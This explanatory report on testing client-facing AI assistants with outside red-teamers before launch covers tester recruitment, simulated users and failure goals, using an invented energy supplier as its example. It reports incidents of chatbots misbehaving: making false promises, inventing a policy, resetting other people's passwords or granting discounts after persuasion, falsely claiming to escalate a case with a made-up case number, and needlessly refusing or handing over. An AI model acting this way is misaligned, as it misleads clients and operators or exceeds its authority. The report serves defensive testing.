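# Testing a client-facing AI system with outside adversarial testers before launch

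## What adversarial testing before launch is

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, is testing in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Client-facing systems are one kind of software that needs it. They converse with an organisation's clients, and sometimes act for them, without a person approving each reply. Examples include an airline's refund chatbot and an assistant that answers questions about gas bills. Testing before launch happens after the software is complete but before any client has used it, so a failure delays the launch but harms no clients.

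The need for adversarial testing grew when chatbots began writing their own replies. Older chatbots chose from a fixed stock of replies, so somebody at the company had approved every sentence a client could receive. Newer ones run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to compose new replies to whatever people type, and nobody can read those replies in advance. Stanley and Lettie (2024) describe two cases in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, a report for the American research organisation MITRE. In February 2024, Air Canada had to refund a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed. The airline argued that the correct information appeared elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that some parts of the website were more accurate than others. New York City's chatbot, in service from October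 2023, gave answers that conflicted with the city's own policies. The city added a disclaimer and redescribed the launch as a period of testing, although the public was already using the chatbot.

### The parts, and why to test them together

An invented energy supplier wants a chat assistant on its website. A client writes that her bill has doubled. An input filter screens her message and removes data that the supplier does not want to process. A search component picks a few passages from the supplier's documents, such as its tariffs and refund policy, and passes them to the language model, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. The model also receives the message and the system prompt, a page of written instructions that sets its tone and limits. It then writes a reply or requests an action. The assistant can look up an account, record a meter reading and pay a refund of up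 to £50, and ordinary software carries out these actions. An output filter checks the reply before the client sees it.

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's media and technology authority, lists much the same components. A client-facing system also needs a route to human staff. When the system transfers a conversation to a staff member, this is called a hand-over, or escalation.

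A system can fail even when every part works as designed. Suppose the invented supplier's input filter removes health details for sound privacy reasons, and a client writes about a late bill and mentions that her son is on a ventilator. The filter deletes the mention of the ventilator, so the model offers a payment plan, although its instructions require a hand-over for anyone who depends on powered medical equipment. The model and the filter would each have passed a test on its own.

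Experiments with retrieval show that the problem is real. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) found that a model with documents to consult still gave many of the unsafe answers it had given without them, and also gave new ones. To separate the possible causes, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, put harmful questions to five small open models from 2024 and 2025 under four conditions: no documents, a document containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and unrelated documents. All five gave unsafe answers most often when the answer was in the documents, which were ordinary Wikipedia articles. The models behaved most safely with unrelated documents, so a longer input alone was not enough to cause the problem.

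The two papers differ on how well a test of the bare model predicts the behaviour of the system. According to the earlier one, the safest model without documents will probably be the safest with them. In the later experiment, that held for the two safest models, but the third safest became the least safe of the five once it was given documents containing the answer. A company that picked its model from a safety ranking could therefore have made a serious mistake. The questions in that experiment concerned matters such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, and the size of any similar effect in a billing assistant is unknown. But a billing assistant is useful because it repeats what its documents contain, and it will do so even when they are wrong or out of date.

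Practitioners have reached the same view from experience. Bullwinkel, Kumar and colleagues (2025) drew lessons from testing more than 100 generative AI products at Microsoft. Their first lesson is to understand what a system can do and where it is used, because one model can have different weaknesses in different products. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a trial in which specialist firms tested 17 real applications and were required to test each application, not just its underlying model. One was a customer-service chatbot for public-sector and utility clients in Malaysia. Its owner gave replies that offend local religious, cultural or racial sensitivities as an example of a priority risk, and a general safety test of the model could easily have missed them.

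### Where the term comes from

The "red" in red teaming comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game the Prussian army used in the early nineteenth century, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. They say the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, using independent evaluators to play attackers against classified systems, and that organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work in the 1990s. Few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise up to that time.

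The meaning of "red teaming" became looser when the term was applied to AI. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, that used the term for any organised testing that looks for weak points in an AI system. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, defines it more narrowly as entering prompts into a model to see whether it generates harmful content. That definition suits a regulator of online content, but testing of this kind would miss an assistant that refunds £50 to the wrong person without writing anything harmful.

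Majumdar and his co-authors think that the AI industry still uses the term "red teaming" but has dropped much of the original practice. They object that the industry concentrates on models, a problem that testing the whole system addresses. They also object that testing something already built comes too late, since red teams originally challenged a plan before anyone had acted on it. This second objection is fair to raise against any session just before launch, when testers can show that an assistant mishandles medical cases but are poorly placed to ask whether the supplier should have wanted an assistant at all. On the other hand, testers can only see how all the parts fail together once the system is finished.

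Testers who are trying to make the system fail don't have to pose as attackers, because a confused client who gives two different account numbers may do more damage than a fraudster. Bullwinkel and colleagues have their testers act as ordinary users as well as attackers, and IMDA also counts sending harmless and confusing messages as red teaming.

### Four tests that answer other questions

In acceptance testing, the buyer checks whether the system behaves as specified. The invented supplier's specification requires a hand-over when a customer uses powered medical equipment, so a tester types "I use a dialysis machine at home", the assistant transfers the conversation, and the item passes. An adversarial tester starts from the same rule and looks for a way to break it, perhaps by mentioning the machine only by its brand name, ten messages in, after the assistant has already agreed a payment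 plan. Majumdar and colleagues call the two kinds of testing similar in many ways. Both compare behaviour with expectations, but an acceptance test covers the cases that the specification's writers thought of.

Usability testing checks whether clients can use the assistant. The supplier watches people try to query a bill and may learn, for example, that half of them never find the box for a meter reading. These participants want the assistant to work and tend to cooperate with it.

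Penetration testers try to break into the supplier's computers. They might look for a way into the client database or a way to take the service offline. The supplier could pass such a test and still have an assistant that pays a refund to anyone who tells it a sad story, because getting that refund doesn't require breaking in. The two kinds of testing overlap somewhat. For example, both kinds of tester would report that the assistant can be talked into revealing another client's address.

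Benchmark testing produces a score on fixed tasks. IMDA compares it to an exam, with a question paper and an answer key. Because every model faces the same questions, a buyer can compare models and repeat the test after each change. Ofcom acknowledges that red teaming results do not compare well because each exercise is different. However, red teamers can follow a weakness once one appears. Public benchmarks are also of little use for checking what a system says about one company's refund policy. In the Singapore pilot, testers used benchmarks for general risks such as toxic content, but not to check answers that came from a company's own documents.

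### Why a person has to be there

In a live conversation, the tester reads each reply before deciding what to write next. Suppose the invented assistant says, unprompted, that it can "usually" waive a late fee. No script contains a question about that word, because no one foresaw it, but a live tester can ask what "usually" means and see whether the assistant ends up promising to waive the fee.

Automated red teaming tools can also revise their messages based on the replies they get, and they run far more conversations than people can. Many customer-service benchmarks use a second language model to play the client. Most of the evidence for still paying human testers comes from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an assistant handles airline and retail requests under a written policy.

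Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated client with 451 real people across all 165 tasks and compared their behaviour with that of 31 language models in the same role, including GPT-5.1 from late 2025. The simulated clients were too cooperative. They supplied all their details at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and quietly changed course when the assistant made mistakes, whereas people pushed back. This created an "easy mode" in which the assistant succeeded more often than it did with people. On the paper's 100-point index of likeness to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 for people measured against one another.

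*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a less consistent pattern with an older assistant, GPT-4o from 2024. On retail tasks where the assistant had never succeeded with a simulated client, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Simulation therefore underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. Changing only the model that played the client also moved the assistant's overall success rate between 67.0% and 75.9%.

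A simulated client can also spoil a test by volunteering information the assistant was supposed to find out. *UserProxyBench* (2026), which scores the simulated client separately from the assistant, describes one that opened a telecoms conversation with "I'm John Smith, by the way." If the assistant's job included finding out who the client was, the test could no longer measure whether it would do so.

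These people were playing ordinary customers from written instructions, not trying to make the assistant fail, so the studies provide little evidence about how human and automated attackers compare. They do give good reason to distrust simulated clients as stand-ins for frustrated or forgetful ones, who will make up much of the traffic.

### The invented supplier's session

The invented supplier's instructions require a hand-over in four situations, none of which is rudeness: somebody in the home depends on powered medical equipment, the client cannot afford to keep the power on, the refund due is more than £50, or the client asks for a person.

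Before launch, the supplier brings in 12 outside testers who had no part in building the assistant and have no stake in whether it passes. Each holds 10 conversations, for a total of 120. They use the same chat window that clients will use, with every part of the system running, and the supplier records each conversation in full. The facts call for a hand-over in 40 conversations and not in the other 80. The supplier needs both groups because an assistant that handed over every conversation would get all 40 right but the other 80 wrong, which would make it useless.

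In one of the 40, the tester plays a woman whose monthly payment has risen from £90 to £140. The assistant explains that the new figure is based on an estimated reading and asks for a real one. She says she has already sent it twice. The assistant apologises and offers a £20 refund. She writes back that £20 is a bloody insult, that her husband's oxygen concentrator runs all night, and that she is sick of explaining this to a machine. The assistant says it is sorry to hear this and is passing her to a colleague, and a member of staff joins the chat two minutes later.

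The rules called for a hand-over because an oxygen concentrator is powered medical equipment, and the assistant made one, so the tester marks the conversation as a pass. But IMDA warns that correct outputs can mask faults in earlier steps, as when an application gives the right answer after retrieving irrelevant documents. The woman's last message contained a swear word, a rejected refund and a complaint about machines as well as the concentrator, and the assistant's reply mentioned none of them. If the swearing triggered the transfer, the conversation was a near miss, and a politer customer in the same situation might not have been transferred. The tester can't tell from the messages alone what triggered it.

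## Who counts as an outside tester, and how to recruit them

Testers will produce a conversation like the one about the oxygen concentrator only if one of them thinks to mention the machine late, in the middle of a complaint, and that depends on who the testers are. The supplier wants outsiders, but a tester can be an outsider in knowledge, interests or experience, and an outsider in one of these respects may be an insider in the others.

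### Knowledge, stake and experience

A tester can be an outsider in knowledge, stake or experience. Someone who has never seen the system prompt doesn't know that refunds above £50 require a hand-over, so asks for £300 as a client would. A manager who has promised the board a March launch has a stake in finding no problems in February, even if she knows little about the software. Someone who has looked after a relative on a home ventilator knows from experience what families call the machine and what they forget to say when they are tired.

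The invented supplier could invite four kinds of people:

| Tester | Knowledge of how it was built | Stake in its passing | Experience unlike the builders' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague from another team | Some, through shared documents and jargon | Yes: same employer, same launch | Usually little |
| Contracted specialist in adversarial testing | None, unless briefed | Slight: may want the next contract | Of breaking systems, yes; of clients' lives, perhaps not |
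| Domain expert, such as a home-care nurse | None | None | Yes, in one field |
| Ordinary client | None | None | Yes, but untrained in testing |

The colleague is useful for a rehearsal but does not count as an outside tester. The contractor counts if the supplier sets a fee in advance that does not depend on the result, and has the findings go to someone other than the project's manager. Even a tester with no stake in the system's passing may have other interests. Ahmad and colleagues, describing OpenAI's practice, point out that outside experts often have research or business interests, and that early access to a new model can give them an unfair advantage.

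### The argument for outsiders

Glenford Myers made the classic case for independent testing in *The Art of Software Testing*, first published in 1979. He advised programmers and programming organisations not to test their own programs. He compared testing your own program to proofreading your own writing. Writers know what they meant to write, so they may overlook mistakes, and they don't really want to find them anyway. Even programmers who do want to find mistakes may miss them, because if they have misunderstood the specification, they will probably carry the misunderstanding into the tests, and the program will pass. Organisations can measure deadlines and costs easily but reliability only with great difficulty, so they tend to see thorough testing as a threat to the schedule.

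Suppose the invented supplier's engineers take "powered medical equipment" to mean machines that keep someone alive. They test ventilators and dialysis machines, and the assistant hands over each time, but nobody tests the electric hoist that lifts a disabled man out of bed.

For a client-facing system, the argument has three premises:

1. Builders test what they foresaw.
2. The costly failures include some that the builders did not foresee.
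3. Outsiders foresee different things.

If all three are true, outsiders can find some serious failures that the builders would miss, but they won't necessarily find more failures overall.

Builders tend to test for failures they foresaw, although they can also find surprises by generating random inputs. Some costly failures are probably unforeseen, because builders will usually have fixed the ones they expected. But a team in a hurry may know about a fault and launch anyway. In that case, an outsider doesn't need special imagination to help, because they only need to have no reason to keep quiet about the fault.

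The claim that outsiders foresee different things is the weakest of the three. Twelve software engineers from another company might try much the same messages as the supplier's own engineers. Two old experiments on independent checking of software suggest that a separate team doesn't guarantee better results. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* describes a study, funded by NASA's Langley Research Center, in which two groups built a product from the same requirements and only one had independent checkers. The group with checkers found errors earlier, removed them faster and produced a much more robust system. But because the study had only one group with checkers and one without, a difference in the programmers' skill could also explain the results.

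NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory got the opposite result in the early 1980s. It assigned independent teams to check the work of two projects writing ground software for satellites, then compared those projects with two similar past ones. Page, in *Methodology Evaluation*, set success criteria for seven measures. One target was to halve the share of errors found after acceptance testing began. *A practical experience with independent verification and validation* reports that the method improved neither the process nor the product. This comparison is also weak, because past projects differ from present ones in many ways. Neither experiment varied the checkers' backgrounds, which are the subject of the third premise.

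Better evidence on that point comes from Seshadri and colleagues, who had people in four countries each do four of 18 retail tasks with a GPT-4o customer-service assistant. In the United States, the assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. The gap between the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between young adults in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were not statistically significant.

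None of these people were trying to break anything. They had the same kinds of tasks and the same assistant, but it failed some of them more often than others. A test team drawn entirely from the group that fared better would have overrated the assistant. So it matters whose experience the testers bring, and a company that hires outsiders who resemble its own engineers gets much less for its money.

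### What insiders find

An obvious objection is that insiders know where the weak points are, and Myers gives it some support. One of his principles is that errors cluster, so a part of a program that has already produced many errors probably contains more, and the developers know which parts those are. He also thought developers were valuable for reviewing the specification and the code, and better than anyone else at correcting errors once they were found.

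An engineer at the invented supplier tries two tests that an outsider probably wouldn't. She knows that the search component returns only a few passages, so she asks a question whose answer is spread across six documents. She also knows that the refund limit applies to each payment, so she asks for £30 twice.

A home-care nurse then tests the same assistant by playing the daughter of one of her patients. She writes that Mum's pump runs all night and the bills are frightening. She means a feeding pump, but the assistant assumes she means a heat pump, as the engineers would have, and recommends a cheaper night tariff. In nearly all of the supplier's documents, "pump" means a heat pump.

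The objection is therefore a good reason to use insiders as well. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI's own teams usually set the first priorities, because they have seen the earlier test results and know what the model should be capable of. The outside experts then narrow or broaden the list. People who have just read twenty suggestions tend to try those twenty, but the supplier can reduce this effect by letting testers pursue their own ideas before showing them the list.

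### How OpenAI recruits and briefs outside testers

OpenAI has used outside testers since DALL-E 2, an image generator it launched in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues say outside testers can discover new risks, test existing safeguards, bring in specialist knowledge and give an assessment with fewer conflicts of interest. Their best example of a new risk comes from GPT-4o's speech feature. Testers found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice, which nobody had intended, and OpenAI then built safeguards against it.

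OpenAI chooses testers to suit the product. For GPT-4 it gave priority to fields such as the natural sciences and cybersecurity, and for DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misleading images and bias. It also considers testers' age, gender, education, location and languages. Outside testers may be individual experts, academic groups or firms that sell red teaming as a service, and some companies open the work to the public and offer prizes.

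The next decision is which version of the system to let them test. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four levels of access. Testing a model without safeguards reveals what it can do at an early stage, but little about the safety of the finished product. Testing a model with some safeguards also lets testers check its refusals. A version with safeguards in both the model and the surrounding system is closer to the finished product, although it may still lack the monitoring and enforcement that operate after launch. The fourth level is the system in public service, which is the only complete version, but clients are already using it by then. The invented supplier needs the third level, with as much of the post-launch monitoring and enforcement as it can switch on early. For example, if staff will watch live conversations after launch, they should also watch the test conversations so that the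 supplier can learn whether watching works.

Testers also need instructions, which may cover the product, its known limits and safeguards, the interface, the risks that matter most and how to record results. When OpenAI is looking for unknown risks, it often leaves the instructions open so that testers can explore. For more structured work, it specifies the subject, the kind of attacker and the format of the findings. Testing in the ordinary product shows how a user would encounter a failure, while a special interface that shows several answers side by side makes comparison faster.

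OpenAI usually asks for findings in a set format. A report contains the prompt and reply, or the whole conversation, with a category, a level of risk and notes on how the tester chose that level. Staff then decide whether the behaviour breaks an existing policy or whether the company needs a new one. For the invented supplier, testers may be most useful when they expose gaps in policy. For example, a tester reports that the assistant did not hand over a conversation about an electric hoist, the engineers reply that a hoist isn't medical equipment, and the supplier discovers that nobody had decided whether it counts as medical equipment.

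This is a company's account of its own practice, and it doesn't report how many problems outsiders found that insiders had missed. It is therefore more useful as a guide to organising the work than as evidence of how much the work achieves. Ahmad and colleagues also concede that the method takes a lot of time and money, and that organisations with fewer resources may not manage it at scale.

### How many testers, and which ones

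A simple formula helps with numbers. Suppose a particular failure exists and each tester has the same probability p of finding it. One tester misses it with probability 1 − p. If the testers work independently, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each tester has a 10% chance of finding a particular failure (p = 0.1), five testers together have a 41% chance of finding it, twelve have 72% and twenty-nine have 95%. With ten conversations per tester, this corresponds to a failure that appears in about one conversation in a hundred. Going from twelve testers to twenty-nine more than doubles the cost but adds only 23 percentage points to the chance of finding the failure.

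A tester has to notice a failure as well as trigger it. Someone who gets the heat-pump reply and thinks it sensible has not found the failure. Myers mentions experiments in which many people overlooked errors that were plainly visible in the program's output.

The formula also holds only if the testers are independent. If all twelve read the same sample messages beforehand and type variations on them, they will tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, twelve testers are no more likely to succeed than one, and the 72% chance falls to 10%.

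Testers do not all have the same probability p of finding a given failure. Suppose that only two of the twelve have dealt with medical equipment at home, and that each of them has a 50% chance of finding the pump failure, while the other ten have no chance. The chance that at least one tester finds it is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. If one of the two is ill on the day, it drops to 50%. Adding ten more testers without this experience to the original twelve would leave the chance at 75%, while adding one who has it would raise the chance to 88%.

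Choosing such people deliberately also works better than relying on chance. Suppose one person in six has the relevant experience and the supplier picks twelve at random. It will get two such people on average, but it has an 11% chance of getting none. Its chance of finding the failure is 65%, compared with 75% if it deliberately includes two. The difference grows for rarer kinds of experience, which in a supplier's client base might include being deaf, or having just left a violent partner who still has the password to the account.

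The supplier should therefore begin with its four hand-over rules and ask who knows most about the situations they cover. It might hire three specialists in adversarial testing, along with a home-care nurse, a debt adviser and someone who used to answer calls for a different energy company. The other six could be ordinary clients, one of whom looks after a husband on home oxygen. Online panels are the quickest way to find ordinary clients, but they reach some groups less well than others. Seshadri and colleagues could find only 22 people for their oldest Black group, compared with about 40 for each of the other groups. A charity or a carers' group may be a better way to find people a panel doesn't reach.

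### People and simulated clients

Simulated clients cost far less than twelve human testers, but they are generally too cooperative, and studies from 2025 and 2026 show how this affects the results.

Zhou and colleagues tested the same GPT-5.2 assistant with people and with AI models playing the customer. The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and a higher share with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%. The people and the models differed partly in style. People sent short messages 29.0% of the time, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o, and were polite in 15.3% of their messages, compared with 49.0%.

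Better prompting did not solve the problem in a small trial of 50 tasks. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini how people behave, some of its habits became more human, but its overall human-likeness score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour did no better than the general ones.

The reasons for failure also differ. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated clients. They blamed the assistant alone for 24.5% of the failures with people and 48.9% of those with simulated clients. They blamed the customer for 62.2% of the failures with people, compared with 40.0% with simulated clients, because people misread things, left things out or did only part of what they had to do. These user errors still matter, because the hand-over rule exists for clients who make them, such as the one who forgets to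 mention the ventilator until the end.

Simulated clients were also worse stand-ins for some people than for others. Seshadri and colleagues compared the assistant's success with simulated and real customers at each level of difficulty. The average gap was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The assistant also served the second group worse, and a company that relied on simulation would know less about how well it served them.

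*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) reports more favorable results for simulation. Simulated customers of a shopping assistant matched people in how often they completed a task and how many turns they took, but they chose different products, used different strategies, and reported less satisfaction and trust. Language models acting as judges agreed well with people on whether a task had succeeded but overestimated how satisfied people were. A supplier can therefore probably use simulation to estimate roughly how long a conversation takes, but should ask some real clients whether they trust the assistant.

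Those simulations all concern ordinary customers. This report has less evidence on automated attackers, and it is older. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) says they could produce many attacks but lacked variety, often repeating known strategies or inventing new ones that did not work. It also introduced a training method meant to fix this, and models have improved a great deal since.

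Zhou and colleagues recommend using both simulated clients and people. Simulated clients can cover everything broadly, and people can then repeat a smaller set that includes each subject and both easy and hard tasks. If the conclusions change when people take over, the simulation was misleading. This advice is for comparing assistants, so a supplier that wants to find failures should adapt it. It can use simulated clients to run the common cases hundreds of times, and save its twelve people for cases where the client is confused, angry or explains the problem badly, because simulation is weakest there. People playing a role are also imperfect stand-ins, since a carer who has argued with an energy company will probably behave differently from a stranger pretending to be one.

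### Pay, consent and confidentiality

Ahmad and colleagues call for fair pay without suggesting a rate. Seshadri and colleagues paid participants the same amount in all four countries. If the invented supplier paid a bonus for each failure found, testers would have a reason to report many small faults and give up on slow attempts, such as a conversation in which a client reveals something important in her tenth message. A flat daily fee avoids this. An ordinary client should not be paid much less than a specialist if she is there because she knows something the specialist doesn't.

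Testers must consent to being recorded. Participants in the study by Seshadri and colleagues read an outline of the procedure first and could leave at any point without penalty. The supplier should also tell testers that it will keep every conversation in full, who will read the conversations, and how long it will keep them. This matters most for testers it invited because of an illness or a debt, since they may start talking about their own lives. Giving them an invented name, account and medical history makes this less likely.

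The supplier will also want a confidentiality agreement, which is fair because a written method for getting refunds out of the assistant is worth money until somebody fixes the fault. But *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that such agreements have kept workers from speaking up about their working conditions. An agreement can cover details of unfixed faults and anything testers learn about real clients, while leaving testers free to talk about how the supplier treated them.

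Ahmad and colleagues warn that thinking like an adversary and dealing with harmful material can cause testers psychological harm, especially those from marginalised groups, and they recommend access to mental-health support. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) traces the strain to the interaction itself, because a red teamer has to take part in the conversation and keep it going. It proposes remedies borrowed from professions that work in a similar way, including a routine for stepping out of the role after a session and more secure employment, and calls for research to test them. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* considers the company of other red teamers one of the most effective supports, which is a reason to have testers work in the same room, or at least to let them talk afterwards.

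Testing with questions about gas bills is much milder than getting a model to produce violent or sexual material, but the tester who looks after a husband on oxygen may still find it hard to type, for the fourth time, that the power is about to go off. She must be able to stop or take a different role without losing her fee. The supplier should recruit one more person with similar experience from the start, because losing her could cut its chance of finding certain failures by a third.

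## The failures testers try to produce

A failure goal is a specific bad result that a tester tries to produce, with a stated condition for having produced it. For example, the invented supplier could tell its twelve testers to "get a refund that the rules forbid", then check its payment records to see whether any of them managed it. This is more useful than telling them to "try to break it", which leaves each tester to decide what counts as broken. One might spend an hour getting the assistant to write a limerick, while another might report a tariff that is wrong by a penny.

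### The four parts of a failure goal

A complete goal states the bad result, who is harmed, the condition for success and the severity. For the refund, the supplier might write:

- Bad result: the assistant refunds money that the client is not owed.
- Who is harmed: the supplier, and eventually the clients whose bills cover the loss.
- Success condition: the payment records show the refund. A promise to pay does not count.
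- Severity: serious, because anyone who learns how to do it can do it again.

Ofcom advises firms to define the harm clearly and to choose their measures for analysing the results. Without a definition of a successful attack, the tester and the engineers will argue afterwards about whether a vague apology amounted to an offer of money. Naming the person harmed stops the supplier from testing only for its own losses.

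Severity should depend on the consequences, not on how bad the conversation looks. The invented supplier could grade a failure as critical if somebody could come to physical harm, serious if a client or the supplier loses money, privacy or a legal right, and minor if it causes only annoyance or wasted time. Some harms are hard to grade. Stanley and Lettie found that most reports of harm to users' wellbeing presumed the harm without firm evidence.

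### Deriving the goals

The supplier can work out most of its goals by listing what the assistant may say, do and see, then identifying the worst possible mistake and misuse for each.

| What the assistant can do | Worst mistake | Worst misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Say what the refund policy is | Tells a client she can reclaim a fee when she can't | A client obtains a written promise of £1,000 |
| Pay a refund of up to £50 | Pays it to the wrong account | Pays somebody who is owed nothing, again and again |
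| Record a meter reading | Adds a digit, so the next bill is ten times too high | A client enters a false low reading |
| See account details | Confuses two clients with the same name | A violent former partner learns a client's new address |
| Hand over to staff | Offers a payment plan to a ventilator user | Somebody ties up the staff with false emergencies |

Mondaq's legal analysis *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* also covers the messages a chatbot receives. A client's message can start a legal process, such as a formal dispute, and the chatbot may fail to send it to the right place. Suppose a client tells the invented assistant that she wants to make a formal complaint, and it apologises and closes the chat without passing the complaint to staff. Everything it told her was true, so a tester looking only for false statements would miss the failure.

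Past incidents are a useful check on the list. Stanley and Lettie searched a public database of AI incidents and found 52 in which a chatbot's output had caused or could have caused harm. They sorted the problems into ten categories, including false information, unintended commitments, leaks and toxic content. Some, such as emotional dependence on the chatbot, matter less to an energy supplier. None of the ten covers missed hand-overs, probably because they looked for harmful things chatbots had written, not for things chatbots had failed to do. So the supplier also needs its own list.

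### False promises and wrong advice

Testers try to get the assistant to state a price, deadline, entitlement or commitment that contradicts the supplier's policy or the client's account, in words that a reasonable client could act on. In an invented example, the assistant tells a client that she can reclaim a late fee within 60 days of paying it, although the supplier only cancels late fees before payment.

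The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, describes how a passenger lost money because of a similar sentence. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt booked two flights, applied within a week and did not get the reduced fare.

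The tribunal found all five elements of negligent misrepresentation: the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was misleading, it had not taken reasonable care over the statement, Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and the reliance had caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. The Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) says the decision does not bind courts in England and Wales, but that they would probably reason in much the same way.

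Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place the month ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot may have been an older kind with fixed replies. The case is better evidence of who is liable for a chatbot's false promise than of how often language models make one.

According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), a support bot at Cursor, which makes a programming tool, told a developer in April 2025 that each subscription now covered only one device. The bot had made up the policy. Moneywise reports that a home-warranty company refused to pay a Utah homeowner $3,000 after its chatbot had agreed to the payment and assured him several times that the money was coming. The University of Sydney's *Woolworths AI agent rambled about its mother* (2026) discusses pricing errors by an Australian supermarket's assistant and explains that a language model has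 no access to current prices unless the company connects it to a live database. The invented supplier's testers should therefore ask about a tariff that changed last week.

### Actions beyond the assistant's authority

If the assistant writes "I have refunded £300" but no money moves, it has made a false promise. It has exceeded its authority only if the supplier's records show an action the rules forbid, such as a £50 refund on an account with nothing owing.

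In a case that came to light in June 2026, people reportedly tricked Meta's support assistant into resetting the passwords of Instagram accounts that weren't theirs, including the Obama White House's old account (Krebs on Security, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta's own AI chatbot*, the assistant treated whoever was chatting as the account's owner, without verifying their identity. The assistant was allowed to reset passwords, so testers who tried only forbidden actions would have missed this failure. Testers also need to request permitted actions while posing as someone entitled to them.

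Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a small British shop whose chatbot reportedly gave a customer an 80% discount code after an hour of persuasion. The customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which the shop cancelled. The story comes from a social media post, so the details are uncertain.

For the invented supplier, testers mainly need to find out which limits the ordinary software enforces and which are only written in the system prompt. The software blocks any single payment above £50, however persuasive the client is. But the rule that a refund needs a good reason is only in the prompt, so testers should spend more of their time testing that rule.

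### Disclosure of another client's data

The tester succeeds if the assistant reveals or confirms anything about an account other than the one the tester was given. For example, if a man asks whether his former wife still lives at number 12 and the assistant says yes, the failure may be critical. Making up an address is a different failure, but it looks the same in the chat. The supplier can tell the two apart by filling the test system with fictional accounts and checking the assistant's replies against them.

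The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) reports that an assistant gave out a private phone number. Two larger leaks had other causes. Chee (2026), in *Bee Cheng Hiang customers’ e-mail addresses exposed*, describes how a bad AI prompt led a Singapore company to expose over 95,000 customers' e-mail addresses in marketing e-mails. SC Media's *Misconfigured AI bot databases leak millions of Sears Home Services customer records* reports that an American repair firm left nearly 3.7 million records, including over 54,000 complete chat logs, in unsecured databases. Testers typing into a chat window would have found neither fault, so the supplier still needs a penetration test and a check of its other uses of AI.

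### Missed hand-overs

A hand-over is missed when a fact in the conversation requires one under the supplier's rules but no member of staff joins. Testers should check the staff's screen as well as the chat, because the assistant may falsely say that it has handed the conversation over. Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, describes a man who sent Facebook's support assistant dozens of messages in April 2026 while asking for a person. The assistant told him it was escalating his case and gave him a case number, but admitted when he challenged it that it had made the number up.

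The success condition also needs a time limit. Suppose a client of the invented supplier mentions her ventilator in her third message, but the assistant keeps discussing payment plans and transfers her only after her twelfth, when she is furious. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that human help did much less to restore service quality once frustration had built up. Staff who stepped in on their own initiative, before the monitoring software raised an alarm, could resolve the problem and partly repair the customer's mood. The conversations that set off the alarm may have been harder from the start, so the delay may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the supplier could reasonably require the assistant to transfer the client in its first reply after she mentions the ventilator.

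The law is starting to set time limits too. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), from 1 January businesses in California must try to connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes or call back.

A hand-over that does happen, but for the wrong reason, is not a miss under this condition and needs a separate check.

### Needless hand-overs and refusals

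Here the tester plays a client whose problem the assistant can solve and whose situation triggers none of the hand-over rules. The tester succeeds if the assistant transfers the conversation or declines to help. For example, a client of the invented supplier wants to submit a meter reading, and the assistant passes her to a colleague because the reading is higher than last month's. A crude filter can also cause a refusal. Mitchell mentions that Virgin Money's chatbot once treated the word "virgin" as offensive.

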